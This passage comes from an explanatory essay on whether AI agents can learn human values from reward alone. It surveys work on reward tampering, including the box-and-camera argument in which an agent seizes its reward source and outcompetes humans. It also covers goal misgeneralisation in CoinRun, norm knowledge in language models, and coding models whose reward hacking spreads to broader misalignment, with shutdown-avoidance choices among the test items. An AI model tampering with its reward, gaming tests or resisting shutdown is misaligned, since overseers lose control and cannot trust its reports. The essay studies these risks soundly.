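The caregiver's timing matters too. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a parent would more naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, and that their agent would then treat moving boulders as the goal. A child can usually tell that the praise is for helping. People use rewards to communicate, and the learner needs some way to interpret them. The simulation also leaves out the difficulties Byrnes describes, because every reward arrives on time, goes to the right act and is welcome.

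### What has to be there from the start

Nobody in this dispute thinks children are born with a complete set of values. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that food that is painfully spicy to people in one place can be normal in another, where milder food seems bland. Some people put their families first, and others try to be impartial. Adults may encourage a child's curiosity or treat it as a vice. Climate and terrain are unlikely to explain all these differences, so many of them must come from other people. Evolution could not have prepared children for every ritual a society might invent. A learner with firm expectations about what people value needs fewer lessons but may learn the wrong thing in a society that doesn't match those expectations. Being able to learn such different values may require a long childhood.

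This variety also complicates the plan of teaching an AI good values the way parents teach children. When Patel suggested it, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents manage to teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without settling the question. Sutton expected children to go on developing values their parents find strange.

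In the dialogue *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked what makes such teaching work. A child who is scolded for stealing could conclude either that stealing is wrong or that they should avoid getting caught. Alexander wondered whether evolution has given people a tendency to draw the first conclusion, and whether an AI without that tendency would draw the second. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this and several other things would go wrong at once. He said that even if one or three of them happened to work as they do in children, that would not be enough.

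Yudkowsky's answer is a prediction about AI, not a finding about children. The simulated learner gives some reason to think that a small addition can have a large effect on what an agent learns to value. The same agent would have learned to visit a red square if the caregiver had rewarded that, so the caregiver determined what the agent came to value. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that their learners are "socially motivated". Without Rₛ in its reward, the agent would have had no reason to go where the caregiver wanted. They also built in the rule that the agent's prediction of approval counts as a reward once the caregiver has gone.

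These additions are short when written as a formula, because the simulation already represents approval as a number. A child has to recognise approval in a face or a tone of voice before enjoying it, and something must make it enjoyable. Any attempt to build a social drive into an AI faces the same problem. Byrnes, who is working on how the brain's innate rewards could depend on a person's thoughts, believes there is an answer, but a complicated one that science hasn't found yet.

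## Whether an agent learns the reward signal or what it stands for

An artificial agent receives a caregiver's approval as a number produced by equipment such as a button or a camera. While the equipment works and nobody interferes with it, the number rises when the caregiver is pleased. An agent trained on this number may come to pursue the caregiver's satisfaction, the number itself, or something else that happened to correlate with both.

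Suppose a robot works in a care home where residents press a green button when they feel content, and each press gives the robot a reward of 1. The robot is reward hacking if it pesters people until they press the button. If it presses the button itself, it is reward tampering, an extreme kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure. Perhaps the robot trained in winter, when the most contented residents sat by the sunny window, and it learned to wheel people there. In a July heatwave it still wheels them there, even though nobody presses the button.

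Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an agent exploiting a badly chosen reward scores highly on it, whereas a misgeneralising agent scores poorly because it competently pursues a different goal. Misgeneralisation can happen even if the designer specified the reward perfectly.

### The box and the camera

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published a thought experiment in *AI Magazine* that assumes the problem of choosing the right reward is already solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera picks up.

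Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. To choose actions well, the agent needs a theory of where its reward comes from. Its reward may follow the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The two have always agreed, so all the agent's past experience supports both theories equally.

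The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper has 1 written on it, the box theory predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera theory predicts 1. The agent gets 1. The test could not have come out otherwise, because the box affects the reward only by changing what the camera reads.

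An agent that plans ahead has a good reason to run this test. Suppose the box is stuck at 0.6, and preparing the paper costs the agent one step's reward. The agent gives the camera theory a probability of p and has N steps left. If the camera theory is right, it can gain an extra 0.4 on each of those steps, so the test is worthwhile when

0.4 × p × N > 0.6

Even if p is only 1 per cent, the test pays for any agent with more than 150 steps ahead of it.

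From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera picks up. Holding up a piece of paper isn't enough, because people would take it away. Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently capable agent would try to remove every threat to the camera, from meddling humans to asteroids. It could always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer, so it would outcompete people for all the energy on Earth.

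### What the argument assumes

In the podcast interview Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions and discusses where some of them fail:

| Assumption about the agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms theories about its goal at least as well as a person does | Systems trained for one narrow task |
| It plans rationally and sees the value of information | Agents designed not to, one of which Cohen has built in theory |
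| It has no strong initial bias towards the box theory | Programs that only play chess |
| It can test its theories cheaply | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| It has some way to gain lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | Cohen thinks this one is clearly true |

The third assumption depends most on the setting. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a wire that somebody could cut. If the program assigned the complicated theory a probability of one in a billion, the test above would be worth running only if more than 1.5 billion steps remained. But an agent that works in the world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera theory adds little complexity.

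One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that people would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it that. The agent can then adopt the theory that reward follows the camera unless somebody presses the button. That theory is more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough complications of this kind might make an agent dismiss it.

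The interviewers also asked whether other advanced agents could restrain a dangerous one. Cohen doubts it, because the others would want to secure their own rewards too. The first agent could offer to secure everyone's reward permanently, and the others would have no reason to refuse. This reply assumes that all the agents already believe the camera theory, so it doesn't independently support the earlier steps.

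The box can represent a person. Suppose a woman types in how satisfied she is, and her entries are the agent's reward. If the agent attributes its reward to her satisfaction, it has a reason not to seize power, since she would hate that. If it attributes the reward to the typed numbers, it has no such reason, but it still needs to understand her very well, if only to stop her from switching it off. The argument therefore doesn't challenge the first half of the reward-alone proposal, that an agent can learn to predict people and grasp what they want. This knowledge will make the agent more dangerous if it cares only about the numbers.

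### Agents that can alter their own inputs

This worry predates the thought experiment. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals.

In the same year, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they arrive. For a reinforcement learner, the observations include the reward, so it can set the reward permanently to 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a device, and r the average reward it expects if it has the device but doesn't use it. Using the device is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the agent might at best earn full reward in a world without the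 device. The agent will therefore use the device once

P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the device exists.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent with a fixed goal also used the device, because its designers had defined the goal in terms of observations, which it could fake. An agent that sought to predict its observations used the device to make them predictable. Only an agent that sought knowledge had a reason to avoid constant use, because the observations it faked taught it nothing about the world. However, such an agent could want to learn about people without caring about their welfare.

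Ring and Orseau then let the environment modify the agent's code. In a simplified case, only a change to its code could now reduce the reinforcement learner's reward, so its best policy was the same as that of an agent whose only goal was to survive. The fortress around the camera is a later version of this idea. The agents are idealised planners that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as arguments, not proofs.

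Dewey's alternative was an agent that is uncertain what it should value. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent spreads its belief over many utility functions, which are rules for scoring how things turn out, and updates this belief as it gains experience. It values an action a at

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where h is a possible history of actions and observations, and U is a possible utility function. The post's example is a drone that brings someone a sandwich and can fly to their home or their office. If the drone is 70 per cent sure that a delivery to the office is what counts, and a correct delivery is worth 1, then flying to the office is worth 0.7 and flying home 0.3. A message from the customer is then evidence about which delivery is right, not something to collect for its own sake.

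The designer still has to supply the possible utility functions and decide what counts as evidence for each. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about irrational agents shows that the drone couldn't learn those assumptions just by watching customers. The utility functions must also refer to sandwiches, not pictures of them, or the drone could deceive itself as easily as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent could.

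Bill Hibbard addresses that last problem in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world. An agent then gains nothing by covering its camera if it knows it has done so. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a poor one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function. It then has no reason to replace that function with one that is easier to satisfy, just as someone who wants to end a war has no reason to take a drug that would make them stop minding it. The agent could still feed false information to the unchanged function, and preventing that needs a separate remedy.

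All these designs give up some of the simplicity of "reward alone", because the designer tells the agent, in one form or another, that the reward stands for something beyond the number itself.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

Cohen's interviewers also raised an objection from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argues that a trained agent does not optimise reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the action, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. The network need not have represented the button. Each term in the formula that Ndousse and colleagues used to explain why novices failed to learn from experts belongs to an action the agent took. If the robot never pressed the button, no term makes pressing it more likely.

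The robot may later work out what the button does. By then, on Turner's account, it may care about clearing rubbish. It would then have a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons while the rubbish piles up. People do something similar. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

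Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it won't necessarily end up selecting those that want reward, because it selects equally for agents that want something else that always accompanies reward. If rubbish is the only thing the robot ever puts in a bin, and all the rubbish is red, then an agent that wants reward, one that wants tidy rooms and one that wants red things in bins will all do equally well.

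Cohen has two replies. First, he doubts that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. Second, he argues that a generally useful agent has to work out new goals as it operates. An agent that moves between unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could then interfere with that observation. Cohen accepts that a chess program may simply "want to win at chess", but he describes such a program as having an enormous bias towards one theory of its reward, and says designers who want that result must find out how to produce the bias.

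Much of the disagreement is about which agents to expect. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly from past rewards, and he accepts that an idealised planner built to maximise reward would tamper with it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, mentions the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. The evidence from language models supports Turner so far. These models often exploit badly written tests, but when researchers at Anthropic tried to lead the model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before they receive any.

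If Turner is right, an agent rewarded for helping people could come to care about people, which the box-and-camera argument seems to rule out. But nothing in his account ensures that it will care about people rather than something else that coincided with the reward.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues tested what agents learn when two goals fit the reward equally well. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The program keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall.

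When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right. Its value function, however, gave the highest estimates near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that its value function rated highest. One network had therefore learned two different goals from the same reward, moving right and reaching the wall, rather than the goal of getting the coin.

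Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured the failure on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. Many coins lie on the way, so they compared the trained agent with a simple program that always moves right:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin at the far right | 59.13% |
| Trained further to pursue both possible goals | 65.42% |
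| Trained further on the goal a person picked | 71.70% |

After 200 million steps of training, the ordinary agent did less than four percentage points better than a program with no information about coins. Armstrong and colleagues think even this advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The last two agents used ACE, a proprietary method owned by a company where Armstrong works. ACE compared pictures from 50 of the new levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin, which supplied the single bit of information that the reward had not provided. The test covers only one game.

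Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how hard it is to predict which goal an agent will learn. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another maze, an agent got reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when they were plentiful it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. It had learned to treat a means as an end, which would be a serious mistake in an agent learning what people care about.

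More varied training helps a lot. When just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. Trained to find cheese in the top right corner, it kept heading there until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

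### Which failure to expect

For both the CoinRun agent and the agent with the camera, two theories fit all their past rewards. The CoinRun agent has the wrong one and can't correct it, because it has stopped learning by the time the coin moves. Cohen regards this as a limit on its abilities. A better agent would test one theory and switch to the other if it didn't get the reward. But if the agent with the camera does this, it will conclude that its reward depends on what the camera sees rather than on what the box shows.

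Varied training can teach an agent to prefer the coin to the wall because the reward follows the coin, but no amount of variety can teach it to prefer the box to the camera, because the reward always matches what the camera picks up. Covering the camera repeatedly would only give the agent more evidence that the reward depends on what the camera picks up.

Goal misgeneralisation is therefore the main threat when an agent trains in a limited range of situations, cannot alter the source of its reward, and then stops learning. These conditions apply to most game-playing agents that researchers have trained among other players, including the sphere-seeking agent that followed a bad guide. An agent trained among people who smile when they are happy may learn to produce smiles rather than happiness. To prevent this, its training would need to include polite smiles and a reward that treated them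 differently from happy ones, so somebody would have to know the difference and think to include it in the training.

Reward hacking and tampering become the greater threat when an agent keeps learning, plans far ahead, and can reach the people or machines that provide its reward. Byrnes describes one danger in letting the learning continue and another in stopping it early. The longer reward shapes an agent's desires, the more closely they fit the reward, including its loopholes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may learn to force people to give good feedback, for instance by kidnapping their families. If the designer stops the process early, the agent keeps whatever desires it happened to have formed, and these may not extend sensibly to new situations. In *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes notes that rewarding the agent for doing what people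 mean doesn't avoid this choice, because somebody still has to turn "what people mean" into a signal.

Cohen's remedies restrict the agent. It could care only about the next hour's reward, assume that any untried plan will go badly, or work in a sealed room with its operator, in episodes that end before the door opens. An agent in that room might still manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would have no interest in what happened outside afterwards. These measures could reduce the danger from an agent that cares only about its reward, but they would not make it care about anyone.

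Byrnes thinks people avoid both failures partly because the brain stops updating some of its desires at the right times. Most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a cup of bubble tea for their spouse, even if a supernatural being promised that nobody would ever know. They would refuse because even the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. On Byrnes's account, the brain learns to recognise suffering when other people are present, and when they are absent it keeps applying what it learned without unlearning it. An agent whose reward depends only on visible behaviour has no such protection, so each time it benefits from breaking a rule unseen, it learns that doing so is a good idea.

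Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner worked in a similar way. It kept helping after its caregiver left, but went wrong when it had been taught too little beforehand. Byrnes calls the choice between the two failures "pick your poison", and has no general answer for when an agent's desires should stop changing.

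## Language models, which learn from text before reward

The game-playing agents could learn about people only while pursuing reward. A language model first learns to predict human text, during a pretraining stage that involves no reward. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly by having it imitate example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human ratings or automatic checks. By the time it receives its first reward, the model can already predict a good deal about what people approve of and why.

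### How prediction teaches norms

In pretraining, the model sees a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log P(the word that came next)

Suppose a story reads "Tom took a phone call during the funeral, and his aunt was", and the next word is "furious". The model's loss on that word is 2.30 if it gave the word a probability of 0.1, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. To reduce its loss on many sentences like this, the model has to learn something about how people expect each other to behave at funerals.

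Each word of text carries much more information than a reward. Turing's pupil needed ten yes-or-no answers to identify one word of a poem from 1,024 possible words, whereas a model in pretraining is given the word itself.

A language model also learns arbitrary human conventions by predicting text. Self-play failed to learn these because they earned no more reward than other conventions. A language model that swapped the meanings of red and green traffic lights would predict human text badly, and training would correct it. The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus learned human conventions in a similar way, because its training kept its play close to recorded human games.

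Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone, but text contains some of the missing information. An observer who sees Ann pay too much for a car can't tell whether she loves the car or fell for a sales trick. Her brother may write that she only bought it because the salesman flattered her, and people constantly write such things about each other's motives. From millions of these remarks, a model can learn what people usually count as a preference and what they count as a mistake. The proof still holds, because writing is also behaviour, and Ann's brother may be wrong or lying. The model learns the assumptions people commonly make about each other, which may be false.

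### How much models know

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this knowledge on 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to estimate the average rating for each combination.

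| Model | Average error, in points | People whose own ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison with people favours the models, because the people gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average. Someone who doesn't mind crying on buses may know that others do. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are mostly reporting a shared norm. Either way, an error of less than one point on a ten-point scale is small.

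The models tended to make the same mistakes. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0 on average, while the models' estimates ranged from about 1.0 to 1.9. Mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, even though it sounds rude. GPT-4.5 also rated reading in church 2.7, far below the human average of about 6.5, perhaps because its estimate reflected reading a novel rather than a hymn book.

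All four models had received further training after pretraining, so their scores can't show what text alone taught them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) avoids this problem by testing four others that had only been pretrained. The models had to judge whether claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" were true or false. When simply asked, the smallest Llama model did little better than chance, and all four pretrained models did worse than their chatbot versions.

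Alizadeh and colleagues then used a method that needs no human answers. It starts with random labels on a few claims, then repeatedly picks a claim and proposes a label for it. It generally keeps the label if this makes the labels, taken together, easier for the model to predict from one another. It also removes contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. The resulting labels agreed with human judgements at least 81 per cent of the time for every model, which was at least as good as training on human labels.

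The knowledge was therefore present after pretraining, but asking a plain question didn't reveal it. The knowledge was also uneven. On a second set of questions, the method raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 96 per cent for everyday morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent for judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant. The researchers had also chosen the moral questions in advance, so the models never had to notice that a situation raised one.

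Studies of what happens inside the networks agree that this knowledge comes early. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models, half of them before and half after training as assistants. To find how a model represents care, for example, they took its average internal activity on scenarios about care and subtracted its average on other scenarios:

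v = mean(care scenarios) − mean(other scenarios)

Yu and colleagues did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These differences helped separate Reddit posts by the moral labels people had given them. When they added such a difference to a model's activity, the model's moral judgements shifted as expected, so it was using this information. They conclude that the structure emerges in pretraining and later training changes parts of it.

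*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) follows one model, OLMo-3, through its training. After 1,000 steps, the model's representation of morality matched its mature form at 0.869, where 1 is a perfect match, and the match reached 0.999 during pretraining. Training on example answers then turned the representation by about 40 degrees, lowering the match to 0.757, and later stages left it there. This was a considerable change to a representation that had already formed during pretraining.

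Pretraining thus gives a model much of the first two achievements, predicting people and understanding what their actions mean. It doesn't determine whose values the model will act on, because the model also learns from that text to continue a bully's threats as fluently as a victim's plea. Even models trained as assistants don't reliably follow norms they have learned. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and similar games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act morally, especially when doing so lowered their payoff.

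### Does reward improve reasoning about other minds?

Reward might still deepen a model's understanding of people. Psychologists test one part of this understanding with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A first-order question is about what one character believes, a second-order question is about what one character thinks another believes, and so on.

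Two studies from 2025 used reinforcement learning to train small models on such stories and reached different conclusions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (the ToM-RL project), trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one, and gained or lost 1 more depending on the layout of its response. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, gave similar rewards to a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on seven combinations of three sets of stories and also tested it on a set it had never seen.

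| Test | Before | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: fourth-order questions, smallest model | 23.8% | 85.8% |
| Lu and colleagues: fourth-order questions, best large model | 17.8% | 94.5% |
| Sarangi and Salam: fourth-order questions | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| Sarangi and Salam: an unfamiliar set of stories | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |
| Sarangi and Salam: listing which characters know something | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% |

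The third row is for a model trained on first-, second- and third-order questions, and the ranges in the last two rows cover all seven combinations of those orders. The two studies' results agree closely on fourth-order questions, which neither study's models had trained on, but differ on what the models had learned.

Two studies found signs that models trained with reward had not learned to keep track of people's beliefs. In the study by Lu and colleagues, one small model's accuracy nearly doubled while its answers became 88 per cent shorter, leaving almost no reasoning. Models trained only to imitate correct answers did about as well as those trained with reward. Sarangi and Salam's model scored 73.3, 77.5, 86.7 and 94.2 per cent on first-, second-, third- and fourth-order questions respectively, so it did best on the questions people find hardest. When they trained it on fourth-order questions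 alone, its accuracy on first-order questions fell from 65.8 to 35.0 per cent.

Lu and colleagues do have evidence that their larger models learned something more useful. They gave GPT-4o-mini one larger model's written reasoning, with the concluding sentence removed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5 to 77.3 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent when it was given a smaller model's reasoning.

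*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai et al., 2026) largely explains the conflict. In one of the question sets that both studies used, a model can get 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions about nested beliefs right by finding the character whose belief contains all the others and reporting where the object was when that character left. It doesn't need to consider what anyone else believes. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of eight popular question sets, including all those that the two earlier studies used for training.

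They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on data sets without known shortcuts. On one set, its accuracy was 46.4 per cent before training, 83.1 per cent after training to imitate correct answers, and 89.1 per cent after reward training in which it wrote out its reasoning. Next, they changed a word or two in each story to reverse the right answer, such as "like" to "dislike". Accuracy fell to 81.2 per cent for the model trained with reward and 66.0 per cent for the one trained by imitation. On a different set, made up of conversations, the model scored 67.5 per cent before training, 70.4 per cent after reward training, and 56.8 per cent after imitation training.

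On another unfamiliar set, the model trained with reward improved from 62.0 to 71.0 per cent, and the imitator only to 63.5.

Reward can therefore improve a model's reasoning about minds when the model has no easier way to earn it, although the gains were much smaller on unfamiliar material. In all three studies, the reward depended on a list of right answers, so somebody had already worked out what each character believed. An agent that learned from its own dealings with people would not have such a list.

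*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can often identify what a character has seen and believes but still fail to predict the character's next action. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to state a rule connecting the belief to the action, for example that a character named Noor will make a latte from a certain pitcher if she thinks the oat milk is in it.

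### Moral rules in the reward

Developers can also use reward to influence which values a model acts on. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with a language model that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, using two rewards based on different moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating raises this sum from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects, so the model should always cooperate. The other reward, based on a duty, penalises the model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, but not for defecting against one who has just defected.

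The models learned to play in line with these rewards. When Tennant and colleagues trained a model to play selfishly and then switched it to a moral reward, it unlearned the selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game for the result to show much about moral behaviour in general.

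Even if transfer were perfect, the credit would belong to the designers' moral theory rather than to learning values from reward alone. The utilitarian model took the other player's payoff into account because Tennant and colleagues had put that payoff into its reward, much as Hughes and colleagues had given their agents a term for guilt. The model didn't have to discover that the other player mattered or what that player wanted.

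What a model has learned from text can make each reward teach it more. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, consider a robot that a person penalises for stealing candy. Ideally, it should then avoid similar wrongs without having to commit each one first. In the simplest case they analyse, the robot has tried two actions, which earned rewards y₁ and y₂, and estimates the value of a third as

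s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

Here t is how similar the first two actions are to each other, and s is how similar the new action is to each of them. Suppose stealing candy and stealing a toy each earned a reward of −1, and t is 0.2. If the robot treats taking a purse as fairly similar to both, with s = 0.6, it expects −1.2/1.2 = −1 and leaves the purse alone. If it sees little resemblance, with s = 0.1, it expects only about −0.17 and may have to take the purse and be penalized before it learns not to.

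Wynn and colleagues tested this with agents that repeatedly chose among described actions and received rewards based on people's moral judgements. They used various language models to measure how similar the actions were. The closer these measures were to human judgements of similarity, the faster the agents learned and the fewer bad actions they took while learning. The agents learned people's values from the reward, but much of the knowledge they needed to generalise from those values came from text.

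### When reward teaches cheating

Reward can also make a model's conduct worse. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass automatic tests. A model can earn the reward by solving the problem, or by writing a program that only detects the tests and returns the expected answers, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures are a structural result of having capable models optimise a stand-in for the real goal, and reports that reinforcement learning did not correct them.

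Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat for reward on coding tasks also became misaligned in situations unrelated to coding. The effect was weaker when the researchers told the models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable.

That result is hard to explain by reward alone, since the model could earn the same reward for the same trick under either framing. Pretraining offers a plausible explanation. In human writing, people who cheat at work often deceive others in other ways, so rewarding a model for cheating may strengthen a whole character it learned from text. When the model has permission, the trick is more like a bluff in poker, which is weak evidence about whether the player is honest elsewhere. If this explanation is right, what a language model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded action means to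 people.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored. But intensive reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the same behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported large differences in how often AI agents cheated in its test scenarios, so the details of training probably matter a lot. A low rate is evidence that a model complies in these scenarios, but it can't show whether the model would behave as well where cheating was harder to detect.

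### Raising a model on chosen text

If most of a model's knowledge of values comes from text, developers could try to instil values at the same stage. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose this as an alternative to adding values afterwards, which they compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". They want to raise a model rather like a child, but through prediction instead of a caregiver's rewards.

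Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I". The model would see someone say they are reading *Moby Dick* today and then read it, rather than just the book's text. A kind grandfather might explain forestry and bring in lessons about stewardship. The material would get harder over time, starting with definitions of honesty and reaching ethical dilemmas in medicine or law much later. Aydin and colleagues expect knowledge and values learned together this way to be hard to separate. Because there is too much text to rewrite by hand, they suggest using existing language models, which behave well enough when no one is trying to subvert them.

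The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and one of its examples shows how much depends on the wording. The grandfather tells the "I" to be kind to others because they will then be kind in return. That is a reason to be kind only while others return it, and the reward-maximiser at the apple tree treated the rule against stealing the same way. A model could also learn to predict the "I" as just another character. Somebody must still choose the values, although Aydin and colleagues think the text could convey them without a formal definition.

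Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related but much simpler idea. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and had it choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices |
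|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

The extra documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They described situations like those in the questions Tice and colleagues had based them on, but the good examples also reduced bad choices on other questions, from 40 to 6 per cent. The bad examples made no difference on those.

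Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the usual text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up behaving better than the one trained on the usual text, possibly because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly.

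These are choices between two written answers, so they measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do. Such predictions matter more for a language model than for a person, because the model acts as an assistant by writing what it predicts an assistant would write. But the further training used example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. It did not include long reinforcement learning on a reward the model could earn by cheating, which would be a much harder test of values learned from text.

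## The 2025 plan for agents that learn mainly from experience

Language models learn most of what they know about human values from text that people wrote. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead. Their chapter takes up the 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough and sketches how people could steer such agents towards chosen goals. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with them about where AI is heading, but predicts that their plan would produce agents that don't care whether anyone lives or dies.

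### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton want to move beyond human data because developers have used most of the best data, or soon will, and because existing text doesn't contain discoveries people have yet to make. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

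Under the 2025 plan, agents would also learn continuously, perhaps for years, instead of handling one short conversation at a time. A health assistant could track someone's sleep and exercise for months and accept a bad week if it led to better health over the year.

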